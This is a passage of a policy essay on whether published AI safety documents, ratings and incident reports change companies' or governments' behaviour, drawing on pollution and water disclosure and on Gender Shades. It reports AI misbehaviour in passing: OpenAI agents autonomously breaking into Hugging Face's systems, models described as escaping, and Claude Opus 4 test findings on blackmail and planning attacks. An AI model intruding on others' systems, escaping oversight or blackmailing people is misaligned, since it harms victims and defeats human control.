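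People who act may still change nothing. In 2006, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, an organisation called Pratham held a village meeting to discuss dismal test results it had collected at the local school. A father told the headmaster that he had kept his son out of the fields for five years so that the boy could learn, but the boy knew nothing. The headmaster, who had no reason to care what the villagers thought, answered that they were donkeys and so were their children. Officials can also defeat a scheme more quietly, as they did with the Indian nurses in the table. Time stamps recorded when nurses were absent so that they would lose pay. This worked for a few months, until local administrators began to grant the nurses more and more "exempt" days.

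Jonathan Fox, who studies citizen participation and accountability, thinks this is where most of the experiments went wrong. Citing a review of 48 studies, he argues that information does little for people who lack the power to use it. Typical trials give people a "low dose" of a few facts and perhaps a meeting or two in one village, even though the cause of the problem may be a ministry that never sent the medicine. They also rarely address people's fear of questioning authority, which is often well founded. Fox recommends pairing citizens who complain with official bodies that can punish. In the Indian state of Telangana, hundreds of facilitators convene thousands of public hearings to audit government programmes. In Puno, Peru, the regional ombudsman's office certified indigenous women as monitors of health clinics, so that staff could not simply send them away.

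Fox's argument fits the experiments with willing officials and the case of Brazil, where the auditors already had the power to inspect the accounts. But it is hard to refute, because a defender can say that the campaign in any failed trial was too small. The repeated Ugandan trial was a fairly serious effort, with meetings and action plans, and it still did not get residents to monitor their clinics. Fox acknowledges that the larger campaigns he prefers are difficult to measure, so for now there is good evidence that small information campaigns usually fail and much less evidence that large ones work.

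If he is right, the campaign groups and regulators who receive a safety document matter more than the number of people who hear about it. A worried voter in California can complain to an attorney general who has the power to sue. A voter in a state without such laws, or where officials don't want to confront the industry, is in a position more like that of the father in Uttar Pradesh.

### Which AI dangers make people act

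The experiments on schools and mayors can't show which facts about AI would move people to act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, sought funding to find out. Its Manifund application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab planned to give randomly chosen groups texts about different harms and then see who would sign a petition or join a campaign.

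In March 2026, the lab published a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults that scored each harm on an index of how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

A score of 100 can't mean that everyone was ready to act, because many people did not sign the petition. The index ranks the harms against one another, and it combines actions that take little effort for someone already at a screen. The petition is better evidence because it was real, but the figure of a quarter is for the whole sample and doesn't show which text made people sign. If the lab kept to the eight groups in its proposal, each had about 430 people, and the trial would have had an 80% chance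 of detecting a difference in petition signing between two groups only if the difference was at least about eight percentage points.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab did not randomly assign people to feel angry, so angry participants may have been more political to begin with. The lab had expected anger to matter. In a 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence, it put grievance first among five ingredients of a successful movement. As one example, it cited the arrest of Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom facial recognition software had misidentified, as a rallying point for the activists who got cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

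The low score for extinction is more convincing than the rest of the ranking. The lab was working for AI safety campaigners, many of whom talk about extinction, and had no obvious motive to tell them it was their weakest subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also ranked extinction last in its message test. The two studies agree less about which messages work. Jobs ranked near the top in that test but were only moderately effective in the lab's trial, even though people often name jobs first when pollsters ask what worries them about AI.

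*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors, gives three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction do so badly. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could soon improve itself at an accelerating pace seems far-fetched. And they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot and coming to harm, but a machine takeover is harder to relate to. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings from famous scientists, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots.

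Searching for information isn't the same as acting on it, and most of the psychological evidence comes from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. The paper also discusses an awkward counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, got through to a mass audience although it was about the end of civilisation. Trippenbach and his co-authors reply that in 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered burning cities. That is a reasonable answer, but it also suggests that a remote danger can move people once something similar has happened, and an incident report can describe such an event.

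None of this research tested the dangers that the state disclosure laws define. Those dangers can be far less severe than extinction, and could include an AI-assisted attack that shut down a city's hospitals. A company's published assessment of that risk need not mention extinction, and a campaigner who wanted people to act on it would do well to describe the concrete danger to hospitals.

Other campaigners have reached a similar view of what to talk about. *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* urges activists to present AI as a matter of material interests instead of an abstract technology, and in it Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes AI as reshaping people's economic and political lives. IPPR, a British think tank, sees an anti-AI coalition forming out of protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes, fears for children's safety and a boycott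 movement called QuitGPT. But people who mobilise over different harms want different things, and a novelist who wants payment for the use of her books has no particular reason to demand better testing of AI for biological weapons risks.

The 2026 essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a way round this. Its author, a technology entrepreneur, argues that rules against familiar harms need many of the same measures as rules against catastrophe, including testing, incident reporting and independent oversight. A public that organised to protect children could therefore end up defending those measures for everyone. He points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew well beyond its origins in child safety. But he calls the link to frontier AI unproven, and the largest protests over AI so far give some reason to doubt it.

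### What the data-center protesters wanted

On 18 July 2026, Americans held 142 protests against data centers in 42 states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Humans First, a conservative campaign group, coordinated them. Its wider aim is to keep AI companies from gathering too much power, but the protesters complained mostly about effects on nearby residents: higher electricity bills, a strained power supply, noise, air pollution and heavy water use. Humans First wanted each community to be able to decide for itself and did not ask for a state or national ban.

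So the protests were only partly about AI, and hardly at all about the dangers that system cards describe. If a town wins, it keeps its water and the company builds the data centre somewhere else, but the testing of the model that would have run there doesn't change.

The protests also cannot have been a response to OpenAI's incident report, which appeared three days later. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous system had attacked it, but two days was too little time to organise demonstrations in 42 states. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies, the people who knew most about the models, published an open letter asking for tools to control the pace of AI research, a request the protesters had not mentioned.

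*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the 300 people at the London march with the hundreds of thousands organising against data centers, and treats the difference as evidence that nearby harms mobilise people better. They probably do, but data-center opponents also have most of what the successful campaigns in Brazil and Uganda had. They know which company wants to build and where. A council or zoning board will vote on a known date, its members live in the area, and a few hundred angry residents can fill the room. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to end a project. In the formula, p is thousands of times larger for these opponents than for someone who marches in London against human extinction.

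Higher officials responded too. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to building large new data centers. Campaigners who want similar pressure for safeguards on AI models may gain more from finding an official with a decision to make than from finding a more frightening or more familiar harm. Most of what companies disclose about their models is not tied to any such decision or to a public meeting that people could attend.

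### A lawsuit from an incident report

Private groups can require an official decision by going to court. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small American nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. As Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised access to computers. It is not seeking money, but has asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. OpenAI has called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

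This is the clearest case so far of people outside government acting on safety documentation. Hugging Face had announced the attack, but OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. Investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, but LASST learned whom to sue from the company's own report. The complaint alleges that roughly 700 AI agents took part, a figure that The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* attributes to reports by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk.

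A few lawyers at LASST read the published accounts of the break-in, found a law that seemed to apply and filed a complaint. They could do this without persuading voters or holding public meetings, even if most of the country never heard about the break-in. Suing AI companies is part of their job, and they had a much better chance of affecting the outcome than a citizen who writes to her senator.

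LASST's right to sue may be the weakest part of its case. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, and Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach, has not joined the suit. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on the staff and resources it had to spend on the incident. According to The Pulse of NH, LASST says it had to divert them from its normal work to inform regulators and the public. If judges reject that argument, groups like LASST will often need to find a victim willing to sue over a disclosed incident, and a victim that does business with the AI company may prefer to settle quietly.

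More lawsuits followed in November, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division and asked a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. The complaint cites recent incidents and warnings by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Such warnings had not persuaded conservatives in the July focus groups, but a lawyer can use an executive's statement as evidence whether or not it persuades the public.

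California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called one of 80 known incidents, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI complained that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has. Nothing suggests that LASST's suit prompted his. The break-in was already famous, and he had his own reasons to act. The state is a much stronger opponent than a nonprofit because an attorney general doesn't have to show that the incident harmed his office.

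## Change by the discloser without public pressure

The groups that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in put pressure on it from outside. A company may also change its conduct because of a document that few outsiders read, which skips the middle of the action cycle. There are several reasons why it might:

- Managers see their own numbers. A plant manager who has to add up a year's chemical losses may discover that he is paying for solvent that evaporates.
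- Investors or business customers react. A few professionals are enough if they control money that the company wants.
- Managers compare themselves with rivals, and nobody wants to come last in a table that competitors and job applicants will see.
- Managers expect regulation. If a bad figure could bring an inspector or a new law, improving it early may be the cheaper choice.

Fear of press coverage could work in the same way. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) models firms as adjusting their emissions in response to a "threat of coverage", so a newspaper might affect emissions at a factory it never writes about.

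Any of these reasons would produce the same visible result, a better figure next year. American factories have published pollution figures since the 1980s, and economists still disagree about which reasons applied and how much of the improvement came from disclosure.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A serious leak at a similar plant in West Virginia followed in 1985. In 1986, Congress passed a law to help communities prepare for chemical accidents, and lawmakers added a requirement that factories publish how much of certain chemicals they release. *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, describes this requirement as a hasty compromise that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first regarded as burdensome paperwork.

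The figures go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Each year, plants report how much of each chemical they released into air, into water and onto land. At first, the requirement covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that handled more than a threshold amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The inventory now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, and plants must also report how much they recycle, treat or burn for energy. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a plant complies with it by reporting them, however large they are.

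The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that print journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures. It also found that, on the day of release, the reporting firms lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value relative to expectations, which would be 0.4% for a company worth $1 billion.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose shares fell furthest on the day the information became public later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Together, the two papers suggest a simple chain of events in which the figures surprise investors, the shares fall, and managers cut emissions to win the investors back, without residents having to read anything.

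Other causes could produce the same pattern. A firm might have had an unusually dirty year or overestimated its first figure. Its shares might then fall when the figure came out, and its next figures would probably be lower even if the firm changed nothing. Investors may also have sold shares in firms they expected regulators to target, and those firms would have had to cut their emissions anyway.

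The share-price evidence has a statistical problem as well. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that earlier researchers had treated each company's share-price movement as a separate piece of evidence, although the EPA releases everyone's figures on the same day. Other news that day, such as a change in the oil price, can move many of the shares together. For N companies whose daily movements have a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ with one another,

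standard error of the average movement = (σ / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In an invented example, the share prices of 100 companies fall by an average of 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the price movements are independent, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points and the fall is significant. If their correlation is 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.66 points, and a fall of 0.5% could easily be chance. Bui allowed for the shared date and found almost no significant share-price effect among oil companies. This doesn't overturn Hamilton's result for other industries, but it makes the $4.1 million less certain than it looks.

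### House prices near the factories

If residents cared about the figures, homes near the worst polluters should have lost value once the figures were public. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) tested this in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes, using price indexes built from repeat sales of the same homes.

Homes are cheaper where emissions are higher, but factories also tend to stand in poorer areas, so Bui and Mayer looked at how prices changed after the release. An additional 408,521 pounds of reported emissions, a large difference between communities, was associated with a price fall of about 0.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could rule out an effect of more than about 0.33%, or $660 on a $200,000 house. Later falls in emissions did not noticeably raise prices either, and communities with high newspaper readership were no exception.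 Emissions also did not fall faster where residents were better able to organise against a polluter.

Moulton, Sanders and Wentland did find an effect, but only near the plants. The EPA extended the inventory to several other heavily polluting industries in 1998 and published their first figures in 2000. News coverage of these figures lowered the prices of homes within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons of emissions. A ZIP code usually covers a much larger area, so both results can be right. Some people evidently noticed the figures, but too few to explain a national fall in emissions.

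### Other rules, and doubts about the figures

Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA counted the Toxics Release Inventory among the country's most cost-effective environmental tools. But there are no figures from before 1987 to show whether releases were already falling.

Bui studied oil refineries to see what else could have caused the drop. Their toxic air releases rose and fell with ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur oxides, which the government regulated directly. Toxic releases were lower where refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, and the strictness of local rules on them also had an effect. Part of the improvement was therefore a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries released less toxic pollution relative to their size in states that had set their own targets for toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that disclosure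 had probably contributed mainly because state and local governments used the data to make stricter rules.

If that is right, the inventory is weaker evidence for voluntary change than its admirers think, and it better supports the direct route, through officials.

The drop in the reported figures may also exaggerate the drop in pollution. Companies choose their own estimating method and can change it without notice. Fung and colleagues mention firms that made only "paper" changes in their methods or definitions, and others that may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly more toxic. Some firms may have deliberately set their first figure too high so they could announce a large drop later.

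Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported drops did not always match drops in the measured concentrations. They also used Benford's law, a regularity in many sets of real measurements by which the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented or carelessly rounded numbers often break this pattern, and the figures for lead and nitric acid did. Later researchers who applied the test to the inventory's release and disposal figures found no sign of widespread manipulation. Passing the test is only modestly reassuring, though, because a company that halved all its true figures would still pass.

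Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters found figures in the inventory that pointed to dangerous emissions, flagrant misconduct and a failure by regulators, yet there had been no public outcry or enforcement. When they checked, they learned that the figures were wrong and none of these problems was real. This casts some doubt on the idea that managers study their own published numbers, since a manager who did would surely have corrected a false figure that made his plant look dangerous.

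### Water suppliers and their customers

American water suppliers are a better test of disclosure, because the law treated large and small suppliers differently. The law had long required suppliers to meet limits on contaminants and report violations to the authorities. In 1996 Congress required them to tell their customers as well, in a yearly report. Suppliers with 10,000 or more customers had to mail the report to them, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

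Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before 1998, a large supplier broke a limit about once every two years. Requiring the larger suppliers to mail reports to their customers reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

The design is stronger than anything available for the Toxics Release Inventory. The data include eight years of violations from before the policy, which show the earlier trend. Suppliers did not choose whether to mail their reports, so the results can't be explained by more conscientious managers choosing to disclose. The smaller suppliers faced the same limits in the same state, so any other explanation would have to account for a change in 1998 that affected only suppliers above the threshold.

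From 1997, a federal fund gave small suppliers technical help, which would have reduced their violations and made the effect of mailing look smaller than it was. A more serious worry is that suppliers take their own water samples. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some had sampled strategically to avoid recording a violation, so fewer recorded violations don't necessarily mean cleaner water.

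Customers can't have forced the change by going elsewhere, because a water supplier is a local monopoly. Some might have bought bottled water, but people drink only a tiny share of their tap water. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a plain account of their study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure, or the expectation of it, as the explanation. They thought it unlikely that suppliers had learned anything from their own reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

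Fifteen years after the Massachusetts study they had changed their minds. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to 46,900 suppliers across the country. Suppliers with 500 or fewer customers only had to hand over a report on request, so the researchers could also test the duty to publish one, for instance in a local newspaper. After 1998, yearly health violations fell by 0.023 per supplier above that threshold and rose by 0.016 among matched suppliers below it:

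effect = −0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039

Suppliers above the threshold averaged 0.119 violations a year, so this is a reduction of about 33%. The reduction lasted at least until 2001, when the data end. The additional duties on larger suppliers had less consistent effects.

| Duty | Applies from | Each duty tested separately | All duties in one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the report locally | 501 customers | About 33% fewer violations | Similar |
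| Mail it to customers | 10,000 customers | No significant further effect | Smaller further reduction |
| Post it online | 100,000 customers | Further reduction | No further effect |

Baker and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the effect depended on customers' income, race, education or politics. They expected political pressure to be stronger in some places than in others, so they concluded that managers had more likely learned to prevent violations and improved their processes.

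That inference seems too quick. The researchers knew customers' characteristics only by county, which obscures differences between suppliers. Managers may also dread seeing their violations in the local newspaper as much in poor counties as in rich ones. If they improved their processes to avoid that embarrassment, the data would look the same. The national result of 33% is also less robust than it appears. When the researchers left out the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared in their preferred model. Those larger suppliers, which also had to mail their reports, may have been responsible for much of the effect.

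Whatever their motive, suppliers broke the rules less often after they had to tell customers about violations, even though customers could not switch suppliers. But the government could enforce the limits they violated, so disclosure added to regulation in this case. Neither study shows that disclosure would have worked alone.

### Gender Shades

The best-known example in AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 study that predates today's system cards. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classified people as male or female from photographs. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. The study named all three companies and reported that the software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

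Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in May 2017. They sent each company the paper on 19 December, without naming the other companies, and the New York Times covered it on 9 February 2018. IBM had improved its software by then or did so soon afterwards, since Buolamwini presented the updated results alongside the study. The other two companies released new versions later in 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first study had not named.

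| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No test | 8.7% | No test | 31.4% error for darker-skinned women |
| Kairos | No test | 6.6% | No test | 22.5% error for darker-skinned women |

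"Actionable Auditing", the follow-up to "Gender Shades", doesn't quite show that named firms improved more than unnamed ones, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos, the unnamed firms, in 2017. Both did worse than the named firms in 2018, but they might have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study, and Amazon because police forces were using its software.

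The pattern of the improvements is more persuasive. Errors fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group that the study had highlighted, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned men had little room for improvement, so any general upgrade would have produced some of this difference. Still, three companies released better versions within seven months of learning of the problem, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The companies could not simply have trained their software on the test pictures, because the researchers had not shared them.

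Gender Shades was an outside audit, and the companies had no say in its tests. A system card is more like the Toxics Release Inventory, because in both, companies report their own numbers.

### What AI companies changed after testing and grading

After early versions of Claude Opus 4 agreed to plan terrorist attacks in testing, Anthropic gave the model extra training, a small example of a company acting on its own test results. It is unknown whether the prospect of publication also influenced the decision, since Anthropic had good reason to fix the problem anyway. The company released the model despite the prospect of headlines about blackmail.

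Comparative ratings are easier to study because they cover several companies and come out repeatedly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Eight of the companies also had grades from the previous edition, in December 2025. If publishing grades shames companies into improving, those eight should have scored higher in the 2026 edition.

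| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Only Meta's rating rose. The ratings may still have helped, because the companies might have slipped further without them. The experts had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement on superintelligence. Even so, there is little evidence that the index has made companies safer.

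Meta's experience shows how hard it would be to establish a cause. Its grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, which embarrassment at placing sixth might have prompted. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. California's law took effect between the two editions. Expected regulation, unlike embarrassment over a low grade, explains why several companies, including those with better grades, acted at about the same time.

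A fuller framework can also raise a grade without any change in how a company treats its models. The experts relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so their grades partly measure how well a company documents itself. Similarly, some factories made their pollution look lower by changing how they estimated it.

The survey is the most plausible case of the index itself changing what companies do. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered it for the first time, on subjects such as whistleblower protection. Five also answered in 2026. Answering counts towards the grade, so companies had a direct reason to do it. However, this was a change in disclosure, and it took fairly little effort.

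Companies moved the other way on a more demanding commitment. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if a model came close to specified danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this retreat in its headline, so the companies got bad publicity, but only after they had changed their pledges.

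Results from Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, have been similarly discouraging. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford, 2025), though the averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, and the company released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 despite the public rankings, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. AI21 Labs' rise is consistent with rankings encouraging disclosure, but one company's rise can't show that the ranking caused it.

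### Which features carry over to AI

Comparable numbers helped in all three of the older cases, but they have to measure the right thing. Factories report pounds, so a pound of a fairly mild chemical counts the same as a pound of dioxin, and a manager can improve the total by cutting the mild one first. AI developers often don't report a common number at all. Gender Shades solved this by running the same test on each company's system and keeping the test pictures private. An outside evaluator could do the same for language models.

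Repeated disclosure matters because one bad figure may be a fluke. Bui describes research by Khanna and colleagues on chemical companies, in which investors seemed to react once repeated reports let them compare a firm with its own past. Repetition should be easier in AI than in pollution, because developers release new models, and so new system cards, several times a year. Readers can make the same comparison only if the developer keeps some of its tests the same. A developer may have good scientific reasons to replace its tests with every model, since old tests quickly become inadequate for new models, but readers then can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or the test.

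System cards already name the company, while the incident files that American states keep confidential expose it only to government. Gender Shades also named several companies together, so each could compare itself with a rival, and none could complain that critics had singled it out, as OpenAI did about California's lawsuit.

The water reports also had agreed limits, which AI documents mostly lack. When a supplier breaks a bacteria standard, both the customer who reads the report and the manager who has to print it know that this is bad. AI developers have no comparable limit for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Companies set their own thresholds, and the *AI Safety Index* criticizes these for often lacking numbers. Without an agreed limit, a manager can usually find a way to describe a result as acceptable. A worse risk is that a company stops looking for bad results,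 and this risk grows once publishing them starts to harm the company.

The cost of fixing a problem probably matters as much as any feature of the document. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could improve their software within months and sell a better product. Water suppliers could change their water treatment without losing customers. But an AI company that holds back a model may lose its market position to a competitor. Publication and grading may well persuade developers to fix faults that are cheap to fix, but the weakened pause pledges suggest that a low grade is not enough to make them accept a serious commercial loss.

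## Policy change: what followed published AI findings

A government can impose the kind of loss that a low grade cannot. It can delay a release, fine a developer or order it to switch off a model. Several stages lie between a published finding and a decision like that:

- Attention: officials talk about the problem in public. Political scientists call this agenda-setting.
- Inquiry: a committee or agency formally demands information or holds a hearing.
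- Bill: a lawmaker introduces a proposal.
- Enacted rule: a legislature or agency adopts something that companies must obey.
- Enforcement: officials use a rule against a particular company.

The stages don't always come in this order, and the early ones take little effort. A member of Congress can raise a finding in five minutes at a hearing. Any member can introduce a bill, but in recent Congresses only about one bill in fifty became law under its own number. The table gives the furthest stage each of four cases reached. Because the stage alone doesn't show why a case got that far, the table also gives a rough judgement of how much companies' published documents contributed.

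| Case | Furthest stage reached | Contribution of companies' published documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail test, 2025 | Attention | Large |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Enacted rule | Moderate, as evidence in an expert report |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Enforcement, reversed within the month | Small, since the trigger was apparently a private warning |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Inquiry and bills in Congress, and a voluntary accord | Large for the inquiry, small for the first bills |

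Of the four cases, published documents contributed most to the one that made the least progress. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the table includes only cases that people noticed. It would omit a system card that no official mentioned.

### How problems reach the agenda

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on American health and transport policy to find out why governments take up some problems and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that develop mostly independently: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when people join the three during a "policy window", which may soon close. These people often start with a proposal and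 wait for a problem to attach it to.

In Kingdon's terms, a safety document mainly adds to the stream of problems. If he is right, bills that appear soon after an alarming publication will often turn out to be older than it, and comparing the dates can test this.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. By his definition, they are also fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a classic example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker ran aground in March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Birkland also found that focusing events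 have less effect when no organised group is ready to use them.

Anyone with a camera can record an oil spill, but when an AI model escapes from a test, only the developer and perhaps the victim can see it, so there is no focusing event until one of them tells people. Incident reports may therefore have an influence that system cards lack, because a test result in a system card may be worrying but hasn't affected anyone.

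### The blackmail test in a House hearing

In June 2025, about a month after Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 system card, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, mentioned the blackmail findings in his opening statement. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, later asked about them, including whether an AI might use his bank information against him. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark said no, on the grounds that companies publish such research. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

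The published finding clearly caused this exchange, because Dunn had nothing else to ask about. But Anthropic's witness raised the subject himself, so the exchange doesn't show that congressional staff were reading system cards.

There is little sign that the finding went any further. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, told the same hearing that he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to follow human values. He argued for it with a film clip about a rogue AI army and a remark by OpenAI's former chief scientist about building a bunker. After the hearing, members sent Clark seven written questions, none about blackmail. He answered them that September (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

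Two of them were about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Representative Haley Stevens asked about Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek's R1 model would answer questions on biological weapons. Clark told her that a later version of R1 had refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions, while two Claude models had refused 13 and 12. The committee, which was set up to compete with China, followed up Anthropic's finding about a Chinese model but dropped its finding about an American one.

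### Where SB 53 came from

The origins of California's law are better documented. In 2024 Scott Wiener got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It would have required large developers to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that its approach lacked enough empirical evidence, and he asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a better one.

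The experts published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version that June. In the final version, they wrote that the evidence of serious risk had grown since March, relying partly on what developers had reported about their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written in system cards that their models were getting closer to giving novices real help with biological weapons. In July, Wiener added safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting to SB 53, which until then had mostly covered whistleblower protections and a public computing centre. He said the changes followed the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September.

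A reader can trace a finding from a company's system card to an expert report and then to a law. This is the best evidence that safety documentation has contributed to an enacted rule. The finding took the direct route, through a few specialists working for a governor who had asked for evidence.

These system cards probably did more to strengthen the argument for a law than to bring one about. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before OpenAI or Anthropic had published any of them, and Newsom had promised to keep working on the subject when he vetoed the bill. The experts also drew on older history, including the tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking, which supports compulsory disclosure because those companies failed to publish. The California Legislature similarly complained that AI developers' voluntary reporting was uneven, so the gaps in companies'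 reporting may have mattered as much as the findings they published.

The US Senate also helped by voting 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. If the ban had passed, Wiener would have had much less reason to expand his bill the following week.

It is hard to say what would have happened without the system cards. California would quite possibly have passed some disclosure law anyway, but the experts would have had a weaker answer to anyone who called the risks speculative.

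### Export controls after a private warning

In June 2026 the US government took its strongest action yet against an AI model on safety grounds, and published documents seem to have had little to do with it. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards meant to limit its hacking ability. Within days the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

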